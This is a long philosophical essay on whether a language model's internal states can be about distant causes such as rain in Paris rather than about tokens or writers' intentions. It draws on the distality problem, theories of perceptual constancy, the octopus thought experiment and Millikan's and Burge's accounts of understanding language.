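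Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, traced the process more closely in twelve models and found two steps. Attention, which moves information between tokens, brings a weak signal from the earlier piece to the last one. A feedforward step, which works on each token separately, then combines that signal with the last piece. Llama 2 7B reconstructed "poor" well from "po" and "or", but did badly at "error" from "err" and "or". Copying a single attention output from the "poor" run into the "error" run made the model treat "err" and "or" as "poor". Across 6,409 such pairs, this kind of intervention closed 53% of the gap between success and failure.

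Kaplan and colleagues describe the second step as retrieval from an "inner lexicon". Busigin and Pinter think it is less like a dictionary lookup, because the reconstruction improved smoothly, with no threshold, as they turned up that step's output.

Whether Llama 2 7B reconstructed a word could depend on how the word was split into tokens. Given "ad" and "vanced", it predicted sensible continuations such as "technology". Given "advance" and "d", it predicted "raft" and "iet", apparently because it treated the "d" as the start of a new word such as "draft" or "diet". A probe on an early layer distinguished successful reconstructions from failed ones with a score of 0.94 for isolated words and 0.97 for words in sentences, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

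### Is the word a distal object?

A word might be a modest first example of a distal object that a language model recovers from tokens. The case is fairly good in English by the five tests for constancy. The input varies about as much as it could, since two versions of a word may share no tokens. The response also differs from one word to another. Kaplan and colleagues counted a success only when the closest vector belonged to the right word, so a state that was the same for every word would have scored close to zero.

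The errors look something like illusions. In text with standard splits, "advance" followed by a separate "d" would not normally come from "advanced", which has its own token. It is therefore reasonable to take the "d" for the start of another word, but this inference fails when an experimenter changes the split, much as a viewer's usual assumptions fail in an Ames room. The model is weaker at separating the word from the conditions that altered it. It detects an unusual split but apparently treats it as a misspelling, much as a person might mistake the shadow on a cup for a stain.

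The remaining test is whether the response follows something in the environment rather than a feature of the input. A critic can object that a word is only a pattern in the input, and for unusual splits the objection is largely right. The pieces "ta" and "ble" spell only "table", so the input fully determines the word. A few lines of code could recover it by joining the pieces, and that code would have perfect tokenization invariance without perceiving anything.

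The objection does overlook that the network never receives the letters, so it cannot simply join them. It has to learn how its tokens are spelled from other evidence. Zheng and colleagues mention one likely source. The tokenizer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has a single token for "dictionary" but splits "dictionaries" into "diction" and "aries", and a model that has learned the spellings can detect that the two words are related. The string of letters is a cause outside the network, though only one causal step before the tokens. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* counts words among the "shallow" linguistic contents that researchers attribute to these models. A model could track them perfectly without representing anything that Coelho Mollo and Millière would place outside patterns in language.

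Misspellings make a stronger case, because the letters no longer determine the word. "Tabel" is probably "table", but it could be "label" or somebody's surname. In "I walked form the mill", the error is itself a correctly spelled word. The right answer depends on which word the writer meant to type. That is a fact about an event at a keyboard, and no rule for joining pieces can recover it. A reader has to infer it, fallibly, from what people usually write and the mistakes they usually make, as vision relies on how surfaces and lighting usually behave. The 40% that Kaplan and colleagues found for misspelled words is therefore better evidence of a distal object than the 80% they found for unusual splits.

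## Why an internal state might be about a distant cause and not the text

When a writer describes the weather, the weather affects which words the writer means to type, and those words affect the tokens a language model receives. A state inside the model could correlate with all three. In philosophy of mind, the "distality problem" is the problem of explaining why an internal state is about a distant cause and not about a nearer link in the same causal chain. Philosophers have mostly discussed this problem using toads as the example.

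When a worm crawls past a toad, cells in the toad's midbrain known as T5(2) cells become active, and the toad usually tries to catch the worm. Light from the worm makes a worm-shaped pattern on the retina, which sends signals along the optic nerve that excite the cells. The pattern causes the activity just as reliably as the worm does, so why does the activity mean that there is a worm, as we would naturally say, and not that there is a worm-shaped pattern on the retina? Garson, in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, introduces the problem with what the philosopher Jerry Fodor called the crude causal theory, on which a state is about whatever reliably causes it, which here includes both the worm and the pattern.

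The crude theory also leaves no room for mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives the example of someone who takes a small fox for a cat. If her belief is about whatever causes it, it is about cats or small foxes, so it is true. Teleological theories use functions as a standard of correctness. On the usual account, the function of a part of an animal is whatever earlier parts of that type did that helps explain why natural selection kept them. The toad's cells would then be about whatever the visual system was selected to respond to by activating them.

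Functions alone do not solve the distality problem. Toads caught worms by responding to patterns of light. Balthazar reports that the philosopher Karen Neander accepts that when selection favours a system for doing one thing by doing another, it favours the system for doing both. The toad's visual system therefore has the function of responding to worms and the function of responding to light.

Philosophers also disagree about which property of the worm the toad represents. A strip of cardboard moving lengthwise also excites the cells, so Neander thinks their activity means that something small and elongated is moving lengthwise. Others think it means "food" or "worm". This is a separate dispute, because all sides take the cells to be about the thing in front of the toad.

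### From rain in Paris to a hidden state

Suppose that it is raining in Paris and a woman called Claire sees the rain from her window. She comes to believe that it is raining, decides to tell a chatbot, and types a sentence, which the tokenizer converts:

rain → belief → intention to report it → sentence → tokens → hidden state

Suppose also that a pattern in the model's hidden states, R, appears after "It is raining in Paris", "Il pleut à Paris" and "Paris is wet today, bring an umbrella", but not after "It is raining in Lyon" or "Paris is dry today". R could be about any of the five earlier links in the chain.

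The length of the causal chain between the rain and R does not by itself prevent R from being about the rain. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) points out that people today can think about Aristotle even though their only causal links to him run through texts and testimony. Coelho Mollo and Millière likewise allow that information about the world can reach a system "through a long and indirect chain". But a theory still has to explain why R would be about the rain, at the far end of the chain, instead of something in the middle.

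### Several routes to one state

The philosopher Fred Dretske proposed a solution in 1986, starting from a case he thought had no definite answer. Some marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that guide them towards magnetic north and so down into low-oxygen sediment, where they thrive. Someone with a bar magnet can lead them upwards to their death. One could equally say either that the bacteria are mistaken about where the safe sediment is, or that the magnets have the function of indicating the local magnetic field and did so correctly. The bacteria have only one way of detecting the sediment, and Dretske saw nothing that would settle which description is right.

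In Garson's example, a kangaroo rat can detect a rattlesnake by sight or by sound, and either one puts its brain into the same state. The snake is the common cause in both cases. The state isn't about the snake's image or its sound, because either can produce it without the other.

By this reasoning, R is not about any one sentence or sequence of tokens. But its three routes meet again much sooner than the rat's do, because each sentence comes from someone who means to convey that it is raining in Paris. R could be about that intention. For the routes to meet only at the rain, some would have to bypass any such intention. An automatic weather station might issue the line "Paris, 14:00, rain, 2 mm" without anyone having noticed the rain. A visitor might write "Everyone on the Rue de Rivoli has an umbrella up" without having worked out why. If R also appeared after these texts, the case that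 it was about the rain would be stronger.

R might also mean a list of stimuli, such as "the English sentence, or the French sentence, or the one about the umbrella". Dretske saw that having several routes to a state does not rule out such a list, so he appealed to learning. Suppose the kangaroo rat can also learn to recognise rattlesnakes by smell, and later by other signs. The list of stimuli that produce the state then keeps changing. If the state means the same thing throughout, it can mean the snake but not any fixed list of stimuli.

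The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this appeal to learning controversial, partly because it seems to imply that senses that work from birth, without learning, have no definite content and so cannot be in error. It adds that Dretske himself later appears to have dropped learning as a general requirement. Slater, in *Naturalizing Semantics*, argues that even when a system does learn, this does not secure the possibility of misrepresentation.

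A model whose weights no longer change does not fit the requirement well. Its vocabulary and context length are limited, so the set of contexts that produce R is fixed and finite, though too large to write out. The set did change during training, as the rat's does, but the rat keeps learning while it uses the state. Dretske's account was not designed for a system that does most of its learning before it is used.

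### Means and ends

Neander's solution relies on an asymmetry between means and ends. Selection favoured toads that responded to certain patterns of light because this was a way of responding to worms. It did not favour responding to worms because this was a way of responding to patterns of light. On her analysis, a perceptual state is about a cause C, and not about a nearer cause, under two conditions:

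1. Selection favoured the system for producing the state in response to C.
2. If selection also favoured responses to the nearer cause, it did so because they were a means of responding to C, and not the other way round.

Garson explains the asymmetry in terms of information. The pattern on the retina carries information about the worm, but not vice versa, because the worm could crawl past in the dark without producing the pattern. On this account, when a state could be about either of two things, it is about the one that the other carries information about, which here is the worm.

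In the Paris chain, this rule leads back towards the rain. Claire's sentence carries information about her intention, her intention about her belief, and her belief about the weather. These relations don't hold in reverse, because it often rains without Claire noticing, and she often notices without telling anyone. The last step, from the sentence to its standard tokens, is an exception because each carries full information about the other.

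The rule doesn't obviously stop at the rain, since rain carries information about clouds. Schulte illustrated this kind of difficulty with an imaginary insect that turns red when it eats potassium. Toads need potassium, so they evolve to catch these insects only when they are red. The redness carries information about the potassium, and selection favoured responding to the redness as a means of responding to the potassium. Neander's analysis then implies that the toad's visual state is about potassium, although she wants such states to be about visible features. For text, this result might be welcome. The model can't observe the rain Claire describes, much as the toad can't see the potassium, and readers usually care more about the rain than about her words.

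A toad responds to patterns of light as a means of catching prey, and it would starve if those responses never caught any. It is less clear that a model responds to text as a means of tracking distant causes. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting tokens, and a description of rain in a novel can serve that purpose as well as one in a true report. If pretraining led a model to track the weather, it would seem to do so as a means of predicting text, which is the reverse of the toad's case.

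Functions can come from learning as well as from evolution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several accounts that allow this, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes the same point about language models. Neander, however, offered her analysis only for sensory and perceptual states. Her critics have pointed out that future events cannot cause present thoughts about them. Models process a great deal of text about things that have not happened. Future rain cannot have caused the tokens in "It will rain in Paris tomorrow", so her analysis cannot explain how any state of the model could be about that rain.

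Ruth Millikan, another philosopher, avoids this restriction by starting from how a system uses a state. The mechanism that catches a frog's prey needs the frog's visual state to correspond to food, because light and retinal images don't feed the frog. On her account, the state is therefore about food. Similarly, what R is about depends on how the rest of the model uses it. If the model uses R to advise people to take umbrellas, and its training favoured advice that kept people dry, then R has to correspond to actual rain. If the model uses R only to predict the next word, it can do so equally well whether or not it is raining.

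### Schulte's three conditions

Burge thinks that teleological theories count too many states as representations. Schulte answered him in *Perceptual representations* (2015) by combining a teleological theory with some of Burge's ideas. In 2018, Schulte used perceptual constancy to address the distality problem, adding three conditions to the basic idea that a perceptual state is about what its system has the function of responding to.

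The first condition is that a constancy mechanism must produce the state. The toad's cells, for example, respond to a 1 cm object at different distances, even though no single type of retinal pattern is present each time.

Balthazar notes that this argument depends on the animal's history. If the toad's ancestors had lived in conditions so uniform that a worm always cast the same image, that image would have been present on every occasion that mattered for selection. It would then have qualified, along with the worm, as what the toad's state is about, even if the toads could have coped with different images. The argument therefore requires that the ancestors actually used their constancy mechanism. R would probably meet the corresponding requirement for wording, since people describe rain in many ways in the text from which models learn.

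A critic can still claim that the content is the list of all the retinal patterns. Schulte's second condition rules this out by requiring the content to be the most natural cause, which he explains as the least disjunctive one, meaning the one least like a list joined by "or". "An object 1 cm high" is less disjunctive than "this pattern, or that pattern, or that one".

The insect's redness and its potassium are both non-disjunctive causes of the toad's state. Under the third condition, Schulte chooses the more immediate cause, the redness, so the toad represents a red speck and not potassium.

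The table applies all the conditions to R, assuming that everyone whose words produce it is honest and well informed, as Claire is.

| Condition | What it excludes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Several routes (Dretske) or a constancy mechanism (Schulte) | Any one sentence or token sequence | A list of sentences, the intention, the belief, the rain |
| Learning new routes (Dretske) | Any fixed list of sentences | The intention, the belief, the rain |
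| Means and ends (Neander) | Everything nearer than the rain, if training favoured responses to rain | The rain |
| Least disjunctive cause (Schulte) | Any list of sentences | The intention, the belief, the rain |
| Most immediate such cause (Schulte) | The belief and the rain | The intention |

On Schulte's conditions, then, R would seem to mean that someone intends to report rain in Paris, which makes it about the writer's intention rather than the text or the rain itself. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* reaches a related conclusion by examining how training selects a model's features. It argues that a pretrained model's features represent statistics about which words occur together, and that later training redirects them towards the beliefs people express in text and in their ratings of answers.

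Research on animals raises a similar question about minds as hidden causes. According to *The Semantic Problem(s) with Research on Animal Mind-Reading*, the difficulty of telling whether an animal represents what another animal sees, or only the direction of its gaze, is a special case of the distality problem. The worry about animals is that their internal states don't represent other minds at all, whereas a language model's states may represent a writer's mind but not the things the writer describes.

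One could argue that R is about the rain, not the writer's state of mind, by denying that beliefs and intentions are natural enough. Two people can both believe that it is raining while their brains are in quite different physical states. Balthazar describes a long dispute about properties like this, which different physical conditions can produce. Jaegwon Kim and David Lewis regarded them as relatively unnatural because they closely resemble a list of those conditions, and Fodor disagreed. If Kim and Lewis are right, rain, which is just water falling in drops, may be less disjunctive than any state of Claire's mind, and R would be about the rain. If Fodor is right, R is still about Claire's state of mind.

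The answer also depends on which past occasions count. Schulte requires a cause that is present in every normal situation, meaning the kind of situation that explains why selection favoured the system. For a toad, these are the occasions when it hunted prey successfully. If a model's normal situations include reading novels, both rain and the belief that it is raining are often absent. If they include reading the output of weather stations, the intention to report rain is sometimes absent too. Schulte doesn't say which of these occasions count, because his notion of a normal situation comes from biology.

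Schulte also proposed his conditions only for perception. If immediacy applied to reading in general, a person who read Claire's sentence would think about Claire's intention, but most people would think about the rain. Schulte's theory therefore gives us a reason to say that R is about the writer's intention only if we treat R as a perceptual state. If R is more like a human reader's thought, the theory doesn't show whether it is about the intention or the rain.

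### The dispute over constancy

The first of Garson's three objections to Schulte's theory is that a constancy mechanism is only one way of having several routes to a state. It usually works within a single sense, whereas Dretske's condition also covers an animal that detects snakes by sight and sound. Since Schulte's argument for constancy is the same as Dretske's argument for several routes, Garson sees no reason for the narrower requirement. Schulte can reply that his theory concerns only perception, but Garson thinks a more general theory is better, other things being equal. The difference matters little for a text-only model, because all its input arrives through one channel and Dretske allowed the routes to be different signs within a single sense.

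Garson also thinks that the preference for non-disjunctive causes is ad hoc. Schulte adds it because the theory would otherwise give the wrong answer, while Dretske only has to observe that some animals learn new routes. Finally, Garson argues that the potassium example is about which of the insect's properties the toad represents, not about distality, since everyone agrees that the toad's state is about the insect.

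This last objection is persuasive for the toad but does not apply to the Paris chain. The redness and the potassium are properties of one insect, whereas the belief is Claire's and the rain is part of the weather over Paris, so choosing between them means choosing between different objects. Text therefore raises a version of the problem that Schulte's immediacy condition was meant to solve, even if his own example does not.

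Schulte (2022), in *Constancy Mechanisms and Distal Content*, replied that Garson's criticisms fail and that the Dretskean alternative has two problems, one empirical and one about changing response functions. An obvious empirical worry is that many perceptual states may not be able to acquire new triggers as the rat's can. The worry about functions might start from Garson's claim that the rat's brain has the function of producing the state in response to whatever stimuli its learning recruits. If each new stimulus gives the brain a new function, then at any moment the brain has the function of responding to a definite list of stimuli, which the appeal to learning was supposed to rule out.

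Balthazar's challenge from colour applies to constancy. If a system sees the brightest patch of light as white, that patch is present whenever the system correctly sees a white surface. So constancy cannot rule out the patch, a proximal cause, as what the internal state is about, and immediacy favours it because it is nearer than the surface.

Schulte's remaining option is to appeal to naturalness, but Balthazar doubts that this helps. Being the brightest is a relation between patches of light, but it isn't a list, and many philosophers regard some relations, such as distance, as perfectly natural. The distal cause is also relational. A surface can get its colour by absorbing light of particular energies, and an electron absorbs light only when the energy matches the gap between its present level and a vacant higher one. If the vacant levels are 2.2 and 3.0 electronvolts higher, the surface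 absorbs light of about those energies from white light and reflects the rest.

One could instead call the surface's reflectance the distal cause, which is a single property. But several mechanisms can produce the same reflectance, including gaps between electron levels, vibrating molecules and structures small enough to make light waves interfere. Reflectance then starts to look like a list of mechanisms, and seems no more natural than the brightest patch.

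In text, the counterpart of the brightest patch might be a pattern in which words occur together. Each of the three Paris sentences makes words such as "umbrella" and "puddle", or their French equivalents, more likely to follow. R might respond only to this pattern, which is present in true reports of rain, in lies and in novels. The pattern is relational, is not obviously a list, and is closer to R in the causal chain than anyone's intention. If R responds to it, Schulte's conditions may never give R a content beyond the text. Comparing true and false texts would be necessary to find out whether R tracks the fact or only the meaning.

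### Learning a code word

Suppose Claire tells the chatbot, "When I write 'the geese are back', it's raining in Paris." An hour later, in the same conversation, she writes "The geese are back", and R appears. Has the model acquired a new route to R, as the rat does when it learns the smell of a snake?

There is some reason to think so. The phrase did not produce R before and now it does, and Claire could invent others. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that learning within a context can give a model new functions directed at the world without changing its weights. There is also evidence that hidden states can register structure that only the context provides. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) uses text generated by random walks around an invented map of fruits. It counts a model as having a world model if a probe, a simple classifier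 trained to read a feature off hidden states, can recover the map.

Whether the code word is a new route to R depends on what counts as the stimulus. If the stimulus is the whole context, it includes Claire's definition. That context would have produced R at any time since training ended, so it is just another member of a fixed set of contexts that produce R. If the stimulus is only the newest message, the code word is a new trigger. Burge's proximality principle holds either way, but Dretske's condition gives opposite results in the two cases.

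The second description is the fairer comparison with the rat, because nobody describes animal learning by treating everything that has ever reached the animal's senses as a single long stimulus. If we did, the rat would never learn a new route either. The model's new route disappears when the conversation ends, but Dretske's argument requires only that the list of triggers stays open, and puts little constraint on how long each one must last.

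A more important difference is that the rat learns the smell because it has encountered it together with snakes, while the model accepts the code word because Claire has explained it. The model would accept it just as readily if it never rained in Paris. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, considers this kind of learning even more clearly confined to language than training is. By Dretske's own reasoning, the common factor in Claire's ever-growing list of phrases could simply be her intention to say that it is raining.

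A closer match to the rat would be a conversation in which Claire never explained the phrase. She might write "The geese are back" on some mornings and mention in the evening whether she got wet. The model could work out the connection between the phrase and rain, and abandon it if it stopped holding. But the model would still rely on Claire for both the phrase and the weather. If the conversation also included each day's rainfall figures from an automatic weather station, the model could check both the phrase and Claire's reports against them.

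## The world described as the distal object

Most people who read Claire's sentence "It is raining in Paris" think about the weather rather than about Claire or her sentence. A text-only model might do the same, but it can compare her report only with other text. If her report conflicts with the weather station's, the model can't observe the weather to see which is right. Some linguists and philosophers conclude that such a model has no access to the world described. Others think that writers connect the model to the world, roughly as light connects an eye to a tree.

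### The octopus

The computational linguists Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only on the form of language has no way to learn its meaning. In their thought experiment, two English speakers stranded on separate islands send each other telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A superintelligent octopus, which knows no English, taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and starts answering one of the castaways itself. Its replies fit, so the castaway may not notice. But the octopus has never come across a coconut and has no way to connect the signal for "coconut" with one. Bender and Koller think a language model is in the same position. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad made a similar point in 1990 about earlier kinds of AI, comparing them to someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary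 written entirely in Chinese.

Bender and Koller also expected the octopus to fail when a castaway asked about things it had never perceived, for instance how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that language models often handle such questions plausibly, so a superintelligent octopus should too. This undermines the prediction but not the argument about meaning, because an octopus could answer every question well just by matching signals to signals.

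One reply is that coconuts do affect what travels along the cable. A castaway who finds one is more likely to mention it, so an internal state that correlates with the word also correlates, less reliably, with the fruit. The philosopher Iwan Williams considers this reply in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* and sees a significant obstacle to it, which is that people often use words when the things they refer to are nowhere near. A castaway may telegraph "coconut" because there are none left, and people also talk about absent friends, dead emperors, next year's holiday and unicorns.

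The obstacle is smaller for whole statements than for single words. Napoleon is absent whenever someone types his name today, but people write "Napoleon lost at Waterloo" far more often than "Napoleon won at Waterloo", largely because he lost. Statements therefore keep some connection to the facts they report, despite distance and the passage of time. Fiction and falsehood are a bigger obstacle. Thousands of sentences place Sherlock Holmes in Baker Street, although no such detective ever lived there. To learn about the world from text, a reader has to treat these sentences differently from the ones about Napoleon, even though they can look alike.

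### A match with the world or with the text

Williams is more interested in another possible link between a model and the world, a likeness of structure. Red, for example, is more like orange than like green. In a study that Williams describes, Abdou and colleagues compared three language models' hidden states for colour words with a standard scheme that places colours close together when they look similar. They found a modest match, in which words for similar colours tended to produce similar hidden states. If *h* is the hidden state for a colour word, *c* is the colour's place in the scheme and *d* is the distance between two items, a perfect match would consist of many pairs of facts like this one:

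*d*(*h*(red), *h*(orange)) < *d*(*h*(red), *h*(green))

*d*(*c*(red), *c*(orange)) < *d*(*c*(red), *c*(green))

The words might be related in the same way. Suppose that people use "red" and "orange" in more similar sentences than "red" and "green", and let *u* be a word's pattern of use:

*d*(*u*(red), *u*(orange)) < *d*(*u*(red), *u*(green))

Williams's rival explanation is that the hidden states match how people use colour words, which matches the colours because people talk about colours they have seen. The hidden states would then match the colours even if the model relied only on the words. A copy of a portrait resembles the sitter in the same way, even if the copyist never met her. But the comparison also gives some support to the view that the hidden states represent the colours, since most people would still call the copy a picture of the sitter.

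Structural similarity does little to determine what a state is about unless we can also explain what role the similarity plays. The same structure can be found almost anywhere if we are free to choose which things to pair up. In one of Williams's examples, distances between states of a frog's brain happen to mirror distances between asteroids in another galaxy, which has nothing to do with how the frog catches flies. On the theory Williams applies, a correspondence helps to determine what a state is about only if the system uses it and succeeds because of it.

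Language models seem to use some relations of this kind. Williams discusses an experiment in which Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick asked models for capital cities. Certain layers turned "Poland" into "Warsaw" by adding a particular vector to the hidden state. The researchers then added the same vector while the models processed other prompts, and it turned "China" into "Beijing" and "Somalia" into "Mogadishu". Often it only made the capital a more likely answer, and in 37% of cases it had no effect.

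The vector could reflect a relation between places or a habit of using certain words together. The two usually give the same pairs, but Australia's name probably appears more often with Sydney than with Canberra, and Nigeria's more often with Lagos than with Abuja. Williams proposes using such cases to test which one the model relies on. Researchers would adjust the hidden states to match the real capitals more closely, then separately adjust them to match the most common word pairs, and see which change improved the model's performance more. Researchers have found internal maps of cities in some language models and, as Millière and Buckner report, an internal record of the board in a model trained on games of Othello. Altering these states changes the output, but Williams notes that the city experiment did not test the alternative explanation, that the states match patterns in the text.

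The result of such a test depends on what counts as good performance. Suppose Poland moves its capital to Kraków, few people hear about it, and nobody retrains the model. "Warsaw" is now wrong if the model's task is to give true answers, but still right if its task is to predict what people write. Similarly, a copyist should keep the crooked nose that the painter invented if the task is to reproduce the portrait, but not if it is to record the sitter's face.

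### The route through human observers

Coelho Mollo and Millière think that a text-trained model can have both an informational link to the world and the function of tracking it. The link runs through people, who see the rain and write about it. Most people know of Aristotle and enriched uranium only through other people's words, but their thoughts are still about Aristotle and uranium. Coelho Mollo and Millière regard a language model as extending such chains of testimony. They add that word order often follows the order of events. "I came, I saw, I conquered" lists three actions in the order Caesar performed them, so a system that learns patterns of word order can also learn something about the order of events.

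A related argument concerns the words a model produces. Millière and Buckner explain that Mandelkern and Linzen draw on the philosopher Saul Kripke's theory of names, on which "Napoleon" refers to Napoleon because of a chain of use that goes back to his naming, even if the speaker knows little about him. A model's output might refer to him in the same way. But Kripke also required each speaker to intend to use the name as the previous speaker did, and it is unclear whether a model can have such an intention. Even if the output does refer to Napoleon, this doesn't show that any hidden state represents him, since a printing press also produces sentences about Napoleon and we don't think any part of it represents him.

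The case for the hidden states therefore depends heavily on the model's history. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that predicting the next token is a task within language, so they rely on the later training, which uses responses that people have ranked, usually with truthfulness among the standards. Developers train a second network to predict the rankings, then use its scores as rewards to adjust the model's weights. Because this process favours true answers over false ones, they argue, it gives the model the function of producing true answers. The states it shapes can then represent things in the world, and misrepresent them when the model gets the facts wrong. The model need not be right very often, since a system can have a function that it performs badly.

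The philosopher Patrick Butlin doubts that next-token prediction could do the same. A pretrained model may correctly say that Richard I reigned before King John, but it may have learned only that such sentences are common. People can use the model as an encyclopedia, but on Butlin's view this does not change its function, because its training did not select it for being right about kings. He does not extend this doubt to every chatbot. A medical chatbot, for example, has to diagnose a patient from a conversation, and it succeeds only if it is right about the patient's condition, such as a rash. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, therefore groups Butlin with Coelho Mollo and Millière, who also think that chatbots can refer to the world in a way that purely pretrained models cannot.

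A model could still represent the world in order to predict text. Williams's example is a model that represents the real capitals but departs from them when it continues a text by someone who is bad at geography. Pretraining rewards prediction, but Millière and Buckner call it a fallacy to infer from this that prediction is all a model does. Goldstein and Levinstein also reject the argument that models fail to represent the world because developers train them to predict the next word. These replies show that a pretrained model might track the facts, but not that tracking them is its function, since, as with the rain in Paris, the model would track them in order to predict text.

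Human ratings also have a weakness, because strictly speaking the training favours answers that raters believe. A rater who hasn't heard about Kraków, for example, will prefer "Warsaw". The rater's belief stands between the fact and the reward, just as Claire's belief stands between the rain and her message. Coelho Mollo and Millière could answer that the developers care about raters' beliefs only as a guide to the facts, which is the order of means and ends that Neander's theory requires. This answer is reasonable where raters can check the facts, but weaker where they share a mistake, because the training then rewards the mistake every time. A reward that did not depend on anyone's opinion would make a better case. If readings from an automatic rain gauge in Paris determined which of a model's answers were rewarded, the model would acquire a function that concerned rain, whatever people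 believed about the weather.

Søgaard objects to making reference depend on training history. Suppose a pretrained model is already so good that later training leaves all its weights unchanged. The models before and after this training are identical, yet on this view only the second refers to anything. If someone put both on a website, whether a user's copy had states about rain would depend on which of the two identical files they had downloaded. Søgaard finds this absurd and holds that both models refer to the world, partly through their internal structure and partly through their links to writers.

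The result is less strange for functions in general than Søgaard suggests. If frost splits a stone into the exact shape of an axe head, the stone is still not an axe. But relying on history does have a drawback, because no experiment on the hidden states could distinguish the two copies. Researchers who want to know whether a model represents the rain would have to study how the model came about as well as how it works.

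### Hearing rain through English

In Millikan's account of language, the world described is the distal object of reading, as a tree is the distal object of sight. She holds that someone who hears and understands "It's raining!" perceives the rain. She means literally that rain sounds one way on a roof, another on snow and another through English. Her argument, much of which appears in her chapter *Direct Perception Through Language*, has roughly five steps.

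1. Perception translates signs into representations of what they are signs of. A pattern on a rabbit's retina is a sign of a fox, and the rabbit can recognise the fox without representing the pattern.

2. A sign of a sign is also a sign of the further thing. At Millikan's home, a certain sound means that the dehumidifier has come on, which means that a power cut is over. The sound is therefore a sign that the power is back.

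3. A perceiver can go straight from the first sign to the last thing in the chain. A child who doesn't know that the dehumidifier makes the sound can simply hear it as the power coming back.

4. Sentences are signs too. Millikan, in *The Language-Thought Partnership*, argues that statements stay in use because they produce true beliefs often enough to suit both speakers and hearers. Under the right conditions, what people say varies with how things are, as light varies with the objects that reflect it, though she admits that sentences carry much more "static".

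5. Understanding a sentence is another translation of this kind. A hearer normally goes straight from the words to the rain, without forming beliefs about the words or about what the speaker intends.

If this is right, a model could in principle register rain in Paris without representing Claire's sentence or her intention, just as the child hears the power come back without thinking of the dehumidifier. Schulte's preference for the most immediate cause implied instead that the model's state is about Claire's intention.

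Millikan's chapter also suggests an answer to the problem of fiction. A sign works only within a certain domain. In her summer cabin, a sound like the dehumidifier's comes from the refrigerator and means that the propane has not run out. Anyone who moves between the two houses has to interpret the sound differently in each. Likewise, "It is raining in Paris" is a sign of rain in a weather report but not in a novel. A model that perceived rain through text would have to be sensitive to this difference.

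In *Why Verbal Understanding is Unlikely to be an Extended Form of Perception*, the philosopher Pierre Jacob rejects Millikan's conclusion and contrasts it with the tradition that began with Paul Grice, in which a hearer's task is to recognise the speaker's intentions. Someone in Paris may say "It's raining" on the phone and mean that it is raining in Chicago. The sentence names neither city, so the hearer has to work out which one the speaker means. "John's book" is similarly ambiguous, because John may have written the book, bought it or lost it. These cases challenge Millikan's claim that hearers can bypass the speaker's mind. But the hearer may still end up thinking about the rain rather than the speaker, since recognising the speaker's intention could be a step towards learning about the weather.

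Jacob also points out that the account leaves out much of language. A command does not describe a fact that anyone could perceive. People also tell each other that there is no greatest whole number, or that democracy is the worst form of government apart from all the others, neither of which anyone could perceive. Burge's example of economic recession is another such case. At best, then, Millikan's claim covers reports of perceptible things such as rain, and much of what a language model reads falls outside it.

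In *Hearing it rain*, Osorio-Kupferblum sees a difference in kind, even for perceptible things, between hearing a dog called Fido bark and hearing someone say "A dog is barking". Hearing the bark, a particular sound from a particular dog, adds to the listener's memories of barking dogs, while the statement only draws on those memories and evokes an image that comes from many remembered dogs. The bark also carries much more detail, from which a listener might tell that Fido is agitated or hoarse, or that he has sneaked into the kitchen.

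The point about particulars matters because, for Burge, perception always picks out an individual. It does less damage to Millikan's view when the sentence is also about an individual. "Fido is barking" names a dog, and Claire's message reports one spell of rain, which helped cause the message. On richness, Millikan agrees that language conveys less than perception, including less about where things are in relation to the hearer, but she describes this as a loss of content, not of directness. We still say we see things through thick fog, though that view is also poor in content.

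Osorio-Kupferblum's remarks about attention are harder to answer. Someone who attends to the sound of rain on a roof can learn how heavy the rain is, but someone who attends to the sounds of "It's raining!" instead of its meaning learns about the speaker's voice. Light from a dog varies with many of the dog's properties, but the word "dog" is the same for a terrier and a wolfhound. Millikan accepts this contrast and restricts her claim to whole sentences. Sentences do vary with the facts, but only through conventions that a reader has to learn, and Burge's objection to the salmon applies to them too.

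In *Content Preservation* (1993) and *Interlocution, Perception, and Memory* (1997), Burge argues that people are entitled to accept what others tell them if they understand it and have no stronger reason to doubt it. They have to see or hear the words first, but on his view this perception only enables them to understand and is not part of what justifies the belief they form. He compares the role of perception here to that of memory in a long proof. A mathematician who reaches the last line has to remember the earlier ones, but facts about her memory are not premises of the proof.

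On this account, someone who reads Claire's message perceives the words and understands a claim about the rain, but does not perceive the rain. The account also fits Burge's view of vision, on which the visual system has to form a definite perception from ambiguous light. Claire's reader instead takes over a thought that Claire has already formed, that it is raining. The reader may have to resolve some ambiguity in her words, but does so by working out which thought she expressed.

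Millikan and Burge's disagreement affects how to interpret a language model that responds in the same way to "It is raining in Paris" and "Il pleut à Paris". If Millikan is right, the model could be doing what a person does when recognising rain both on a roof and on snow. If Burge is right, responding in the same way to a sentence and its translation is a matter of understanding, and the closest parallel to perceptual constancy is recognising a misspelled word. Burge's account shows that a text can be about the world without its reader perceiving the world. It does not settle whether a language model understands anything, because Burge was writing about people, who have concepts and can weigh reasons to doubt what they hear.

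### A reader that has never perceived anything else

In Millikan's account of how children learn language, as Osorio-Kupferblum describes it, infants first learn to track objects through the senses, and find out how the thing they see also sounds, feels, tastes and smells. They then learn to track the same objects through words by watching their parents do things and talk about them. They learn words for absent things by filling in the gaps between words they already know, much as they see a whole dog when only its head and tail are visible. A text-only model has to fill in the gaps without the earlier experiences, whereas the octopus has presumably at least seen rocks and crabs.

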